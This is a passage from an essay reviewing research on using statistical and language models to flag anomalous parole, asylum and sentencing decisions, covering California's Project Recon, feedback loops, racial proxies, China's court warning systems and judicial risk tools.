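Much of Hong's effort went into getting around a limit on how much text models could handle. Stanford HAI's *Is Natural Language Processing Ready to Take on Legal Hearings?* (2021), written by two members of the Recon team, explains that most models of the time had worked only on passages of 500 to 1,000 words. In the standard design, doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation. The models also struggled with questions that take several steps. To find the date of a man's last write-up, for example, a program has to identify every write-up, match each to a date and pick the latest.

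Length was still a problem a few years later. *Judge AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which the trial judgment and the precedent were too long for OpenAI's GPT-4o. But GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025, accepts about a million tokens (words or pieces of words), enough for dozens of California hearings at once. The model may still misread a transcript that fits, so the harder problem now is checking its answers.

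Language models help where hand-written rules are not enough. *What Are the Facts?* (2025) describes an attempt to extract the facts of the crime from criminal judgments. The researchers added a language model to their rules because nobody could list every form and combination of words that a court might use.

Knap, Kvapilíková and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Criminal Court Decisions*, went further with Slovak judgments and tried to turn each description of a crime into a row of data. On drink-driving cases, the model at first extracted only 52 per cent of values correctly. After legal researchers rewrote the instructions, it got 70 per cent. Their vagueness had confused people too. Two law students working from the original instructions agreed about the status of the driver's licence in 18 per cent of cases, and with the revised ones they agreed in 74 per cent. (They had also had more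 practice by then.)

Checking a model by running it twice can miss its errors. In the study by Knap and colleagues, the model made much the same mistakes both times when asked why the police had stopped the driver. The two runs agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.67 but with the correct answers at only 0.12, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

These were short passages with fairly concrete facts. In *On the role of parole candidates' language in parole board hearings*, Büschken, Donnelly and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 for what sounds like a harder task, rating how much remorse candidates expressed in 1,659 parole hearings in Nevada and Kentucky. On a sample that research assistants sorted into high and low remorse, the model agreed with them at a kappa of 0.95, compared with 0.79 for evasiveness. The hearings averaged 1,706 words, less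 than a tenth of the California average, so the study doesn't test the model on long transcripts.

Tables of case facts usually leave out remorse, so a reviewer will wrongly flag fewer decisions if a model can rate it. In the simplest regression on Büschken and colleagues' data, Black candidates were 7 percentage points less likely than white candidates to get parole. Adding information about the hearing and how the candidates spoke reduced this gap to 4 points.

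The other 3 points may still have been unfair, because a model and five research assistants could agree perfectly about who sounds remorseful and yet share a prejudice about what remorse sounds like. The board also takes in things that a transcript can't convey, such as whether a man was crying.

### Asylum judges and mug shots

Hong's results on commissioners closely resemble findings from American immigration courts, where one judge decides whether a person who fears persecution may stay. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag found that a Colombian applicant in Miami had a 5 per cent chance of asylum with one judge and an 88 per cent chance with another in the same building.

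In *Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions* (2017), Dunn, Sagun and colleagues trained a model on asylum cases. It predicted the result with about 80 per cent accuracy on the day the case opened, using only the judge's identity and the applicant's nationality, with no information about what had happened to the applicant. Some judges were much more predictable than others, and the highly predictable ones tended to hold fewer hearings before deciding.

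These judges may make up their minds in advance, or conditions in some countries may be so bad or so safe that nationality settles most claims. The differences between judges in the same building are harder to excuse. An accuracy of 80 per cent is alarming because the court is supposed to hear each person's story.

Ludwig and Mullainathan used a model of judges' decisions to find an influence that nobody had thought to look for. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024), they trained a model to predict from a mug shot alone whether a judge would jail the defendant before trial. The mug shot accounted for up to half of the variation in judges' decisions that any of their models could predict.

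The model doesn't show which features it responds to, so the researchers used a second program to alter faces gradually until the predicted chance of jail went up or down, then asked people to describe what had changed. From these descriptions, they found that judges were more likely to release defendants who looked well groomed and defendants with fuller, heavier faces. Race and other demographic facts did not explain either pattern, nor did features that psychologists had already studied.

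A list of unusual decisions would miss such a preference if most judges shared it. Ludwig and Mullainathan found it by examining what the model had learned. A decision model can therefore reveal a shared bias even though it can't identify the people that bias harmed. Grooming might, however, be a proxy for something a judge may properly consider, such as whether the defendant was drunk or has somewhere to live. The researchers present their findings as hypotheses to test.

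### Getting hold of the records

These reviews depend on data that the agency under study usually holds. The Recon team asked for California's transcripts in April 2018 and received most of them that October, because the law clearly makes them public. But the prison department argued that candidates' race was not part of the public record. After about nine months of negotiation and a lawsuit, a court ordered the department to hand over each candidate's race and whether the candidate had hired a lawyer. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, represented the researchers. Without the court order, Hong could not have reported on who gets private lawyers.

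Other researchers have had more trouble getting records. Büschken and colleagues contacted all 50 states at least five times. Nine had suitable public records, but California refused them access, and several others charged for each recording, which made a large sample too expensive. They used Nevada and Kentucky because those states supplied plenty of recordings for free. Georgia's law classifies its parole board's information as "confidential state secrets".

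Bell and colleagues worry that even when an agency cooperates, researchers who depend on it for data could be subject to *regulatory capture*, in which a regulator gets too close to the industry it is supposed to oversee. In their own work, an official asked them to drop a team member who had published evidence of racial disparity in parole decisions, and suggested the board's own top lawyer as a replacement, but they refused.

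A researcher who needed to finish a thesis and had no legal support might have agreed. The project would then have avoided the awkward questions from the start, so nobody would have needed to suppress a finding. Hong recommends stronger public-records laws and wants researchers to report publicly when an agency turns them down. She also thinks university ethics boards should check whether an agency can influence the research before it begins.

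### Did anyone act?

Bell and colleagues took inspiration from an earlier project done by hand. David Baldus and others collected information from thousands of death penalty records and found that a death sentence was more likely when the victim was white than when the victim was Black. Warren McCleskey, a Black man whom a Georgia jury had sentenced to death for killing a white police officer, used the study to challenge his sentence.

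In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Supreme Court accepted that the study indicated a racial disparity but ruled five to four against McCleskey, whom Georgia executed in 1991. The Court held that the evidence did not establish a violation of the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection or its ban on cruel and unusual punishment. McCleskey had to prove that the people who decided his own case had acted with a discriminatory purpose, which a pattern across other cases could not prove.

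The study had more effect elsewhere. Kentucky and North Carolina passed Racial Justice Acts in response to this kind of evidence, although North Carolina repealed its law in 2013. The research also helped courts carry out *comparative proportionality review*, in which they ask whether a death sentence is excessive compared with the punishment in similar cases. This review is very close to what Bell and colleagues call reconsideration.

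A California prisoner with statistical evidence that the parole board's refusal to release him was anomalous would face a problem like McCleskey's. A court can overturn the refusal only if the record lacks even a "modicum" of evidence that he is still dangerous. Showing that the board released 90 out of 100 similar men wouldn't meet that test if his file contained, say, one worrying psychological report. He also has no right to an appointed lawyer for the challenge.

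The board could act without a court. Its review unit can recommend changing a decision, which the full board can then overturn. The governor can reverse decisions in murder cases, and governors have often used this power to block releases the board had approved. Gray Davis reversed 97 per cent of grants, and Jerry Brown reversed 14 per cent in 2015. California therefore has long experience of correcting parole decisions, but it mostly looks for people who should have stayed in prison.

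Project Recon has not yet reported how many flagged refusals a board would reverse. When Hong finished her dissertation in March 2023, reconsidering individual cases was still a next step, and several thousand of the people in her data were still in prison. The closest thing to a test of flagging is by Todd and colleagues (2020), who used language models to pick out unusual California hearings. According to Büschken and colleagues' summary, the models' hit rate was similar to that of human experts. The hit rate measures only how well the models found unusual hearings, so it doesn't show whether the decisions were wrong or whether anyone changed them.

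The US Social Security Administration has gone much further in using such tools on its own decisions. Its judges hear claims for disability benefits, and its Appeals Council can send faulty decisions back to them. *A Government Success Story* (Ray and Lubbers, 2015) describes how the council began to record, in a form a computer could analyse, why it sent cases back. The agency could then see which errors kept recurring. It built training around them and gave judges a tool for looking up their own returned cases. Ray helped to run the programme, so this is an insider's account.

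The agency later added software called Insight, which Engstrom and Ho (2020) discuss in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*. It flags possible errors in draft decisions, such as a mismatch between what the judge says a claimant can physically do and the jobs the judge thinks the claimant could hold. The standard is mostly the agency's own rules and the decision's internal logic, so a judge can't defend such a mismatch by saying that colleagues make it too.

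This caught on, while Project Recon had to sue for its data, because the agency owned the records, had the power to send decisions back, and would have less work later if there were fewer errors. Nobody outside was accusing it of anything, either. For the same reasons, the agency is unlikely to discover that the rules themselves are unfair, or that judges as a group are too harsh.

Flagging errors can also have little effect. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, studied the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over veterans' benefits. For nearly fifteen years, the board picked 5 to 10 per cent of its draft decisions at random and had staff lawyers check them. If they found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could fix it before the decision went out. Because the selection was random, the researchers could fairly compare checked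 and unchecked decisions, using records of almost 600,000 cases.

The checks did not appreciably change how often veterans appealed or how often a court reversed the board. People flagged the errors here, so a good program might find more. But the researchers trace the failure mainly to the board's incentives. The board used the same reviews to produce its own official accuracy score, and every error the reviewers flagged lowered that score.

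## Can a system built to correct decisions entrench the patterns behind them?

The veterans' board spent nearly fifteen years flagging errors to little effect. A model that flags decisions could do worse if it has learned the board's prejudices, because it may direct reviewers to the files of people the board already treats well.

The researchers who have proposed these systems disagree about how serious this danger is. Laqueur and Copus write that using a model to choose cases for review is "largely immune" to the charge that algorithms embed and cement bias, because people still make every decision. They add that the court can keep retraining the model on its latest rulings, so its predictions will become less prejudiced if the judges do. Bell and colleagues think that a tool that only flagged unusual cases would make existing inequities last longer, and they argue against building one,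 though people who heard about their project often suggested it.

The disagreement is partly about which bias to worry about. Laqueur and Copus respond to the concern that a model will preserve old norms after judges have abandoned them. Bell and colleagues worry about prejudices that commissioners still have.

### Two groups with identical records

Suppose 200 parole candidates have identical records and belong to two groups of 100. The board grants parole to 80 people in group A and 30 in group B. Reviewers rank the decisions by degree of error, the gap between the decision and the model's prediction.

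| Decision | Number of people | Degree of error if the model can tell the groups apart | Degree of error if it can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused, group A | 20 | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| Granted, group B | 30 | 0.7 | 0.45 |
| Refused, group B | 70 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| Granted, group A | 80 | 0.2 | 0.45 |

A model that can tell the groups apart predicts 0.8 for everyone in A and 0.3 for everyone in B. Its list starts with the 20 people refused in A, followed by the 30 people in B who got parole, whose release now looks suspect. The 70 people refused in B are below all of them. If the board reversed every decision with a score above 0.5, it would release everyone in A and nobody in B.

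A model that can't tell the groups apart predicts 0.55 for everyone, because the board released 110 of the 200. All 90 refusals then have the same score, and 70 of them are in B. If reviewers reversed half the refusals in each group, the release rate would rise to 90 per cent in A and 65 per cent in B, and the gap would shrink from 50 points to 25.

This better result requires the board to release more than half of such candidates. If it instead released 40 people in A and 10 in B, the second model would predict 0.25 for everyone, so grants would score 0.75 and refusals 0.25. Reviewers would start with the 50 people who got parole, and reversing those decisions would narrow the gap without freeing anyone. A board as strict as California's could avoid this by reviewing only refusals.

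Laqueur and Copus are right that people still make the decisions, but reviewers decide only the cases they open. If the first model draws up the list and reviewers have time for only 20 refusals, they will never see a refusal from group B, however fair-minded they are.

Retraining updates the model as Laqueur and Copus expect. If the board starts releasing 60 people in B, a refusal there will score 0.6 instead of 0.3 and move up the list. But the commissioners have to change their decisions first, and the model gives them no reason to. Laqueur and Copus also note that machine learning works best with large numbers of cases, which tempts a court to keep training on older rulings made under norms it has since abandoned.

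### Can the model tell the groups apart?

Deleting race from the data doesn't guarantee that a model's decisions won't depend on it. The program at St George's inferred an applicant's race from surname and birthplace. In California, having a private lawyer and getting a high risk rating are both associated with race. Laqueur and Copus remove only chance factors, so their model would still use facts like these. They count machine learning's ability to find stand-ins for missing information as an advantage, but it could also find stand-ins for race after race is deleted.

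An imperfect stand-in can still do harm. Suppose that 90 people in group A and 10 in group B come from the same county, and the model knows the county but not the group. The board released 72 of the 90 from A and 3 of the 10 from B, so the model predicts a 0.75 chance of release for people from that county. It predicts 0.35 for everyone else. The refused people with the highest scores are then the 25 from the county, who include 18 of the 20 people refused in A but only 7 of the 70 refused in B.

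Laqueur and Copus also suggest that courts choose a model through public competitions, judging entries only on how well they predict. In the original example, a model given data on group membership would predict "granted" for A and "refused" for B and be right 75 per cent of the time. Without that data, a model would predict "granted" for everyone and be right 55 per cent of the time. The model that uses group membership would therefore win, although it hides the injustice.

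A board could try to remove every fact associated with race, but some of those facts, such as the risk rating, also help predict danger. Without the rating, the model would flag many refusals of people who are dangerous. A more practical precaution is to train a second model to guess each candidate's race from the same facts. If the second model guesses well, the flagging model can probably tell the groups apart too, and the board should check what share of each group's refusals it flags.

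### Learning from reversals

Bell and colleagues want their tool to learn which flagged decisions the board reverses after review, and to look for similar cases in future. They warn that this could create a cycle. If the tool flags few Black candidates, the board will reverse few of their refusals, and the tool will receive little feedback that would lead it to flag more of them.

Whether the cycle starts depends on how the program learns and who the reviewers are. Suppose fair reviewers read the 25 refusals from the county. They might reverse six of the 18 in A and four of the seven in B, since a larger share of the refusals in B were due to prejudice. A program that learns from the number of reversals will rank A as the better place to look, while one that learns from the proportion reversed will rank B higher and start to correct its own bias.

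If the reviewers share the board's prejudice, calculating proportions won't help. The reviewers might reverse nine of the 18 refusals in A and one of the seven in B. The program will then flag fewer people in B, and the share of its flags that lead to reversals will rise from 40 per cent towards 50. The board could accurately report that the tool was getting better at finding decisions the board would reverse.

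Early results can strongly affect the outcome of a process in which each result makes similar ones more likely. In one mathematical model, an urn starts with one red and one blue ball, and each ball drawn at random is returned with another of the same colour. If the first ball is blue, the chance of drawing blue next rises from a half to two-thirds. Later draws change the mixture less and less, so the proportions settle, but at a level that depends heavily on the first few draws. Laufer (2020), in *Feedback Effects in Repeat-Use Criminal Risk Assessments*, used this urn to represent people who receive repeated risk scores, with each high score making another more likely. In the simulations, a bias too small to detect in a single round could grow into a visible difference between groups. A flagging tool needn't behave this way, because reviewers can also open files it didn't flag.

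### Blind spots and tunnel vision

The tool can also overlook people for reasons that have nothing to do with race. Suppose a few deaf prisoners can't take rehabilitation courses because the prison has no interpreters, and the board refuses them parole because they haven't taken any. If nobody recorded deafness, these refusals look like those of any other prisoners who took no courses. Bell and colleagues call this kind of gap a *blind spot*.

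Recording deafness might not be enough. If only a dozen of 35,000 hearings involved a deaf candidate, flagging those cases could produce at most a dozen reversals. More common facts would produce hundreds, and a program that learns from reversals would concentrate on them. Bell and colleagues call this *tunnel vision*. It may start before the program learns anything. Hong's team dropped some facts because nearly every candidate had the same answer. That makes sense when estimating what influences the board overall, but it removes the facts that matter to very few people.

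People have made a similar complaint about sentencing guidelines, written rules meant to make judges' sentences more uniform. According to *Questioning Blackmun's Thesis* (2024), which sets out to challenge the complaint, criminal justice scholars commonly believe that guidelines make sentences more uniform but less fair because they leave out relevant facts about the case. A flagging tool is less rigid because a reviewer can consider any fact once she opens the file.

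### Would the safeguards work?

Bell and colleagues' main safeguard is to require reconnaissance, the study of the whole body of decisions, whenever anyone uses reconsideration to flag individual ones. This would work very well in the two-group example, because anyone who compared the groups would find a 50-point gap between people with identical records and know not to trust the list. Real records are rarely so clear. Hong's estimate of the gap between Black and white candidates depended on how she treated the psychologists' ratings, so a board could find a defensible analysis in which the gap nearly disappears.

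*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* expresses the hope that making judges' unstated rules explicit will help courts improve. There is some evidence that exposure can reduce a shared bias. Chen, Chen and Yang (2025), in *Women in the Courtroom*, studied six million Chinese civil judgments from 2014 to 2018 and found that women were at a disadvantage. During this period, a reform required courts to broadcast hearings live on a central website, and courts adopted it at different times and to different degrees. The disadvantage shrank as broadcasting increased. The study doesn't test reconnaissance directly, because the public was watching hearings rather than reading statistics. But it suggests that judges can become fairer without anyone telling them which rulings were wrong.

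To reduce blind spots, Bell and colleagues would let a wide group choose which facts to record, including at least the decision-makers, people who have been through hearings, their lawyers, earlier researchers, legislators and members of the public. The developers would consult the group again from time to time, because ideas about what matters change. Older parole studies, for example, recorded gender as male or female without controversy, while researchers now see a need for a nonbinary option. The developers would also publish lists of the facts the tool uses and the ones they rejected, with their reasons.

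A lawyer for one of the deaf prisoners could then point out what was missing. This won't cure tunnel vision, since there would still be only a dozen such cases, but a reviewer could read all twelve transcripts. Less obviously, every added fact gives the model another way to tell groups apart. The list may also falsely reassure readers, who may assume the tool ignores race because race isn't on the list. Laqueur and Copus would let courts publish the model itself. They argue that people would have little reason to game it, since they could win only a second reading.

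Bell and colleagues' other safeguard is to compare the flagged cases with randomly chosen ones. Suppose the tool flags the 20 refusals in group A, and reviewers also read a random half of all 90 refusals, ten from A and 35 from B. If fair reviewers reverse a fifth of the refusals in A and three-fifths of those in B, they will reverse 20 per cent of the flagged cases and 51 per cent of the random ones. The comparison would show that the tool is worse than random selection at finding refusals that should be reversed.

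But if prejudiced reviewers reverse half of the refusals in A and a fifth of those in B, they will reverse 50 per cent of the flagged cases and only 27 per cent of the random ones, so the tool will pass easily. Comparing reversal rates therefore works only if the reviewers don't share the board's prejudice, which is a good reason to use people from outside the board. The random sample is useful either way, because 35 of its 45 files come from B and none of the flagged ones do. A board that published both counts would reveal the problem even if its reviewers couldn't see it.

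Mixing the random files with the flagged ones also gives reviewers a more typical range of cases to compare against. *Punishing on a Curve* (Leibovitch, 2017) found that judges punish the same offence more harshly when their other cases are milder. If reviewers behave similarly, someone who has just read ten refusals of people with outstanding records may be unimpressed by a record that is merely good.

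### Flagging that takes race into account

If reconnaissance shows that being Black lowers a candidate's chances, Bell and colleagues suggest changing how the tool flags cases. It could flag a Black candidate's refusal if the model would have predicted parole for an otherwise identical candidate who wasn't Black. In the two-group example, the prediction for someone in B would rise from 0.3 to 0.8, so the tool would flag all 70 refusals.

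They also suggest looking for anomalies within each racial group and reviewing each group's cases in proportion to its share of the prison population. Neither would be enough alone, because comparing people in group B only with each other keeps the board's low release rate for that group as the benchmark, and the quota sets how many of their files reviewers open but doesn't help reviewers choose which ones.

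Changing the race entry also doesn't change the variables that stand in for race. If a Black candidate has a high risk rating partly because of his race, the model will compare him with a white candidate who has the same high rating, and so underestimate how much his race has counted against him.

In the United States, courts apply their strictest legal test when a government body treats people differently by race. Laqueur and Copus quote the legal scholar Sonja Starr, who argues that basing sentences on statistics about gender and social class is unconstitutional because the Supreme Court "has squarely rejected statistical discrimination". Starr objects to using group tendencies to punish individuals, whereas a flag only gives someone a second reading. But a second reading may lead to release, and a white prisoner who didn't get one could complain that he was denied it because of his race.

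A board might reduce the difficulty by giving everyone the prediction for the better-treated group. All 90 refusals in the example would then score 0.8, and nobody's race would affect his place on the list. But the developers would have to use race to train the model, so a court might still object. Using race to measure the gap is legally safer than using it to decide whose file to open.

### When the record itself is unfair

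So far, the two groups have had identical records. Suppose instead that prison officers write up people in group B for behaviour they ignore in group A, and that the board refuses anyone from either group who has a recent write-up. The board is now consistent, and even race-sensitive flagging finds nothing, because it compares people with the same number of write-ups.

The philosopher Deborah Hellman argues that people have a moral reason not to *compound* an earlier injustice, which they do when they treat its effects as grounds for treating the victim worse. The commissioner compounds the officers' injustice to the prisoner when she relies on their unfair write-ups, even if she had no part in them and they do predict trouble after release.

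Each decision can also affect the evidence for the next. Using data from Philadelphia, Laufer reports that people given longer sentences accumulated significantly more prison time from later sentences. A parole candidate who is wrongly refused spends at least three more years in prison, where he may collect write-ups and lose a job offer, and these could make his next refusal look normal.

The board has to weigh Hellman's reason against others. It can't disregard a prisoner's attack on someone last year just because officers ignored similar attacks by other people. A reviewer who suspects unfair write-ups would do better to study the officers' decisions in the same way as the board's.

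### China's warnings to judges

Chinese courts have built systems that compare a judge's ruling with rulings in similar cases. *中国法院信息化发展报告* (2017), a report on the computerisation of the courts, explains that a judge can know only a limited number of cases, so warning her when her ruling departs from those in similar cases should help such cases get the same judgment across the country. The Diplomat (2019) reported that some courts were developing software that would alert the judge's superiors when a judgment differed significantly from similar ones, mainly in criminal sentencing.

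Some of the Chinese research closely resembles Laqueur and Copus's proposal. Wu (2021), in *量刑自由裁量权的边界* ("The Limits of Sentencing Discretion"), analysed nearly 50,000 Beijing judgments for five kinds of crime and found that the identity of the judge explained 5 to 11 per cent of the variation in sentences. Most judges stayed close to what Wu calls collective experience. Wu would have courts respect these judges' discretion and correct the few judges who depart from collective experience. *人工智能辅助法官决策研究* ("Research on AI-Assisted Judicial Decision-Making") describes a model trained on 460,486 judgments to flag unusually light or heavy sentences, using the consensus in existing judgments as its benchmark. Legal experts checked the method by analysing two of the flagged cases.

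Zhou (2020) objects in *刑事案件“同案同判”的理性审视* ("A Rational Look at 'Same Case, Same Judgment' in Criminal Cases") that no two cases are truly the same and that some differences in sentence make the result fairer. Someone who wants formal sameness will treat every difference in sentence as an injustice. Zambrano similarly criticises researchers who equate statistical uniformity with applying the law correctly.

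Using colleagues' practice as the standard has familiar weaknesses, and in China the judge's superiors also control what happens after a warning. *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice* (Papagianneas, 2023) explains that court leaders used to approve judges' draft decisions. Reforms that began in the mid-2010s ended this but kept leaders responsible for supervising sensitive cases, including any that might conflict with an earlier decision of the same court or a higher one. Leaders had trouble finding these cases, so courts built platforms to detect them. Under national rules issued in 2021, a leader can ask the judge to reconsider.

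The Jamestown Foundation's *Automation and Digitalization of Justice in China's Smart Court Systems* describes the platform in the city of Yibin. Each court decides in advance what the software should flag. The warnings go to a higher court, where a person decides whether the case needs more supervision. A human therefore makes every decision, as Laqueur and Copus require, but this doesn't protect the judge from pressure to conform.

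Luo (2026), in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, reports from fieldwork that some systems warn judges when a draft judgment departs from similar cases, and that judges must justify the departure to court leaders before going ahead. According to Luo, the alerts discourage nuanced reasoning, and judges start with the recommended outcome, then search for precedents to support it. Internal court authorities often define which cases count as similar. Judges also have their careers to consider. *Designing Human-AI System for Legal Research* (2025) notes that courts evaluate lower-court judges partly by how often higher courts change their decisions. Fan (2025), in *被敞视的法官* ("Judges under Surveillance"), compares judges' situation to a panopticon, a prison whose inmates are always visible to the guards, and warns that such surveillance tends to produce merely formal uniformity.

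It is much less clear how far the warnings have changed rulings. Papagianneas relied mostly on official documents and did not examine how judges use the platforms. Stern, Liebman and colleagues (2021), in *Automating Fairness?*, found that the courts' data were incomplete and their algorithms often untested. *Does China Achieve the Goal of Treating Like Cases Alike?* (2024) analysed 523 judgments and found no significant connection between the similarity of two cases and the similarity of their sentences. That study didn't test the warnings, but it gives no sign that they have made sentencing uniform. The evidence for conformity comes mainly from Luo's fieldwork and the incentives judges face.

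China's top judge, Zhang Jun, said in March 2026 that AI must remain "assistive" and that only judges can bear responsibility for rulings (Caixin Global, *China's Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms*, 2026). This may not reduce the pressure on judges to rule as others have, because a judge who alone takes the blame for an unusual ruling has a good reason to avoid making one.

The tool Bell and colleagues propose is safer in some ways, because it flags decisions only after commissioners have made them and could send the list to someone outside the board. It would become more like the Chinese systems if the board counted flags against commissioners. In the two-group example, every grant in group B scores 0.7. If commissioners had to explain each of these grants to their superiors, they might release only 20 people in B the next year instead of 30. A model retrained on that year's decisions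 would score the next grant in B at 0.8, and commissioners would be under even more pressure to refuse. Retraining, which Laqueur and Copus rely on to keep the model up to date, would entrench the prejudice. Flagging only refusals and leaving commissioners' names off the list would remove much of this danger.

### Making an unjust institution look sound

Some critics would object even to a tool that flagged cases perfectly. If an institution is unjust in its ordinary decisions, correcting the unusual ones may make it look trustworthy and weaken the case for changing it. Prison abolitionists argue more broadly that reforms which make imprisonment seem fairer also make it harder to end. Bell and colleagues take the worry seriously and cite James Wynn, a federal appeals judge, who warned in a 2020 opinion that "talismanic references" to big data and machine learning may hide that predictive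 policing depends on existing police data.

California's parole board shows how this might happen. In 2019, it granted parole at 19.5 per cent of its scheduled hearings. If a tool had led the board to reverse 50 refusals, that figure would have risen by less than one percentage point, still far from "normally" granting parole. But the board could have announced that it used advanced technology to find and correct its mistakes, and critics of the other refusals would have had to explain why the technology hadn't flagged them. Bell and colleagues admit that a board could reverse only a handful of decisions and still boast about treating like cases alike.

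"The Recon Approach" argues that the tool offers an opportunity and that people have to decide what to do with it. This is true but not very reassuring, since those people may be the parole board itself. The paper's better answer is reconnaissance, which gives legislators and the public evidence about ordinary decisions as well as unusual ones. Baldus's death penalty research provided this kind of evidence, and two states passed laws in response.

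The critics also have to consider the 50 people who would go home years earlier. Leaving them in prison to keep up the pressure for reform would take away years of their freedom for a change that might never come. Nobody yet knows whether correcting individual cases weakens demands for reform, and Project Recon can't settle the question until a board starts reversing the decisions it flags. The objection is strongest if the board runs the flagging tool privately, because the public would then hear about the 50 corrections without learning how the board decides everyone else's case.

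## Why correct human decisions instead of replacing them?

If reviewers persuade a parole board to reverse 50 refusals, 50 people go home early, but only after the board has made 50 mistakes and someone has noticed them. It would be better to prevent the mistakes, and a model that can flag a refusal the day after a hearing could usually have been used to warn the commissioner before she announced it.

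The New York bail and parole studies strongly support this view, since simulated policies that ranked people by predicted risk did far better than the judges and the parole board.

A board could let the model decide, or show the model's prediction to the commissioner and let her decide. Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, call the usual argument for the first option the "Awful Human Argument" and for the second the "Better Together Argument". They think both are too optimistic, partly because models give too much weight to whatever is easy to count.

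### Is a program easier to repair than a judge?

Suppose a company hires far fewer women than men for its sales team. If a manager made the decisions, a court can ask her why, but she may lie or not know, because people often choose first and make up their reasons afterwards. If a program made them, an investigator can resubmit each woman's application with her sex changed to male and see whether the score changes, much as Joe Collier did at St George's.

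Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, argue from this contrast that discrimination should be easier to prove when a program is involved. Nobody can work out what such a program will do by reading its code, but anyone with access can run it and examine how it was built. A second program, the trainer, used past data to build the one that scores applicants. Whoever set up the trainer had to choose an outcome to predict, the facts to use and the past cases to learn from. If the chosen outcome was evening hours worked instead of sales, that might explain the gap. If none of the choices explains it, the cause may lie outside the company, for instance in unequal schooling.

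A developer who finds a bad choice in a program can change it and retrain the program, but people are harder to change. Ludwig and Mullainathan point to experiments that exposed racial bias in how American employers screen CVs. The findings became widely known, but little changed in the next two decades.

All this requires someone to keep the records. Kleinberg and colleagues want developers to be required to store the training data and every other component, and to make them available for testing. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. St George's shows another limit, since the school used its program for years even though it was easy to test.

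A decision model makes human decision-makers somewhat easier to examine. Hong could estimate how a candidate's race changed the odds of parole in California, which is roughly what Collier asked about the St George's program. But Collier tested the program that made the decisions, while Hong had only an approximation of the board, and two reasonable versions of it produced different results. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore seem right that programs are easier to examine and repair. This doesn't show that a board should hand its decisions to a program, because the program may also need more repairs.

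### Why have the tools in use disappointed?

Ludwig and Mullainathan, who also co-wrote the discrimination paper, admit that risk tools in American courts have a poor record. Some were no more accurate than the judges they were supposed to help. In some places, decisions returned to the old pattern within a few years. They blame the people who build, buy and use the tools, not machine learning itself.

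One mistake is to predict a single outcome when the judge has several aims. A prediction of reoffending covers most of a bail decision, where the judge mainly has to consider whether the defendant will come back to court or commit a crime. It covers only part of a sentencing decision, where the judge also has to consider remorse, personal circumstances and what punishment the crime deserves.

Developers also rarely work out when a judge should overrule the score. Suppose a defendant with a low score turns up drunk. The judge is right to ignore the score if drunk defendants miss more court dates, but otherwise she has discarded a good prediction for an irrelevant reason. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe some evidence from the study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, which covered only 62 judges. A minority of them did better than the algorithm they could override, and these judges were less likely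 to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of how they will behave.

Buyers often can't tell a good tool from a bad one. An agency might want to know which offenders would benefit from a social programme but end up with a tool that instead predicts who will reoffend. In the United States, a new drug has to go through randomised trials before it reaches the market, but algorithms faced no similar requirement when Ludwig and Mullainathan wrote in 2021.

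They also helped build a better bail tool for New York City, introduced in November 2019. The old tool had recommended release for 32 per cent of Black defendants and 41 per cent of white defendants. The new one recommended it for 83.9 per cent of Black defendants and 83.5 per cent of white defendants. Judges still made the decisions, and they released white defendants at a rate 3 percentage points higher. Someone who wants to replace judges could cite this gap in support, while Bell and colleagues could cite it as a reason to study the judges. The gap doesn't prove that the judges were prejudiced, since they may have had relevant information that the tool lacked.

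A tool that would be fair if it made the decisions itself can have unfair results when it advises a biased person. Suppose a commissioner believes that, among candidates with a certain record, 40 per cent of Black candidates and 20 per cent of white candidates would reoffend. The actual rate is 20 per cent for both. A tool that ignores race gives her a single rate of 20 per cent for this record. If the two groups are the same size, her own estimates average 30 per cent, so she lowers each by ten points, to 30 and 10. The gap between them stays the same. If the tool instead reports a rate of 20 per cent for each group, the figures directly contradict her belief that the groups differ.

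Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, prove a general version of this result and test the idea in an experiment. Participants estimated how well people had done on a maths test, using average scores for similar test-takers. When the averages combined men and women, participants estimated that men had done better, although women had. When participants got separate averages for each sex, the difference in their estimates disappeared. Gillis and colleagues describe these results as preliminary.

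### What happens when decision-makers get advice?

The most relevant evidence for a parole board comes from Pennsylvania, where the board began to use machine-learning forecasts of whether a prisoner would be arrested after release, and whether for a violent or nonviolent crime. The board still made the decisions. *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions* (Berk, 2017) estimates the effect on releases from circumstances that were close to a randomised experiment. It estimates the effect on later arrests with a form of regression discontinuity, which in its simplest version compares people just above and just below a cut-off, because they should otherwise be much alike.

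The forecasts apparently didn't change the overall release rate, but they seem to have changed who was released. On the balance of the evidence, re-arrests fell for both violent and nonviolent crimes. Laqueur and Copus could only simulate this kind of improvement for New York, but here a real board seems to have achieved it by taking advice before deciding. This is probably the best single piece of evidence against waiting until after the hearing. The study doesn't settle whether the prisoners who stayed in because of a forecast deserved to, and counting re-arrests can't measure what they lost.

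Studies of judges are less encouraging. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report on the first randomised field trial of risk scores in court, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who received the scores followed the recommendation 70 per cent of the time, but they made about as many mistakes as judges who didn't. The 70 per cent figure overstates the scores' influence, because judges often agree with a recommendation they have never seen.

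A review of 22 studies found that risk tools were associated with 37 per cent lower odds of imprisonment and 15 per cent lower odds of reoffending. More than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, so the reviewers considered the evidence weak. Judges in Virginia often overrode the sentencing recommendations they received, and the influence of those recommendations seems to have declined over time. When judges departed from the recommendations, Black defendants tended to get longer sentences.

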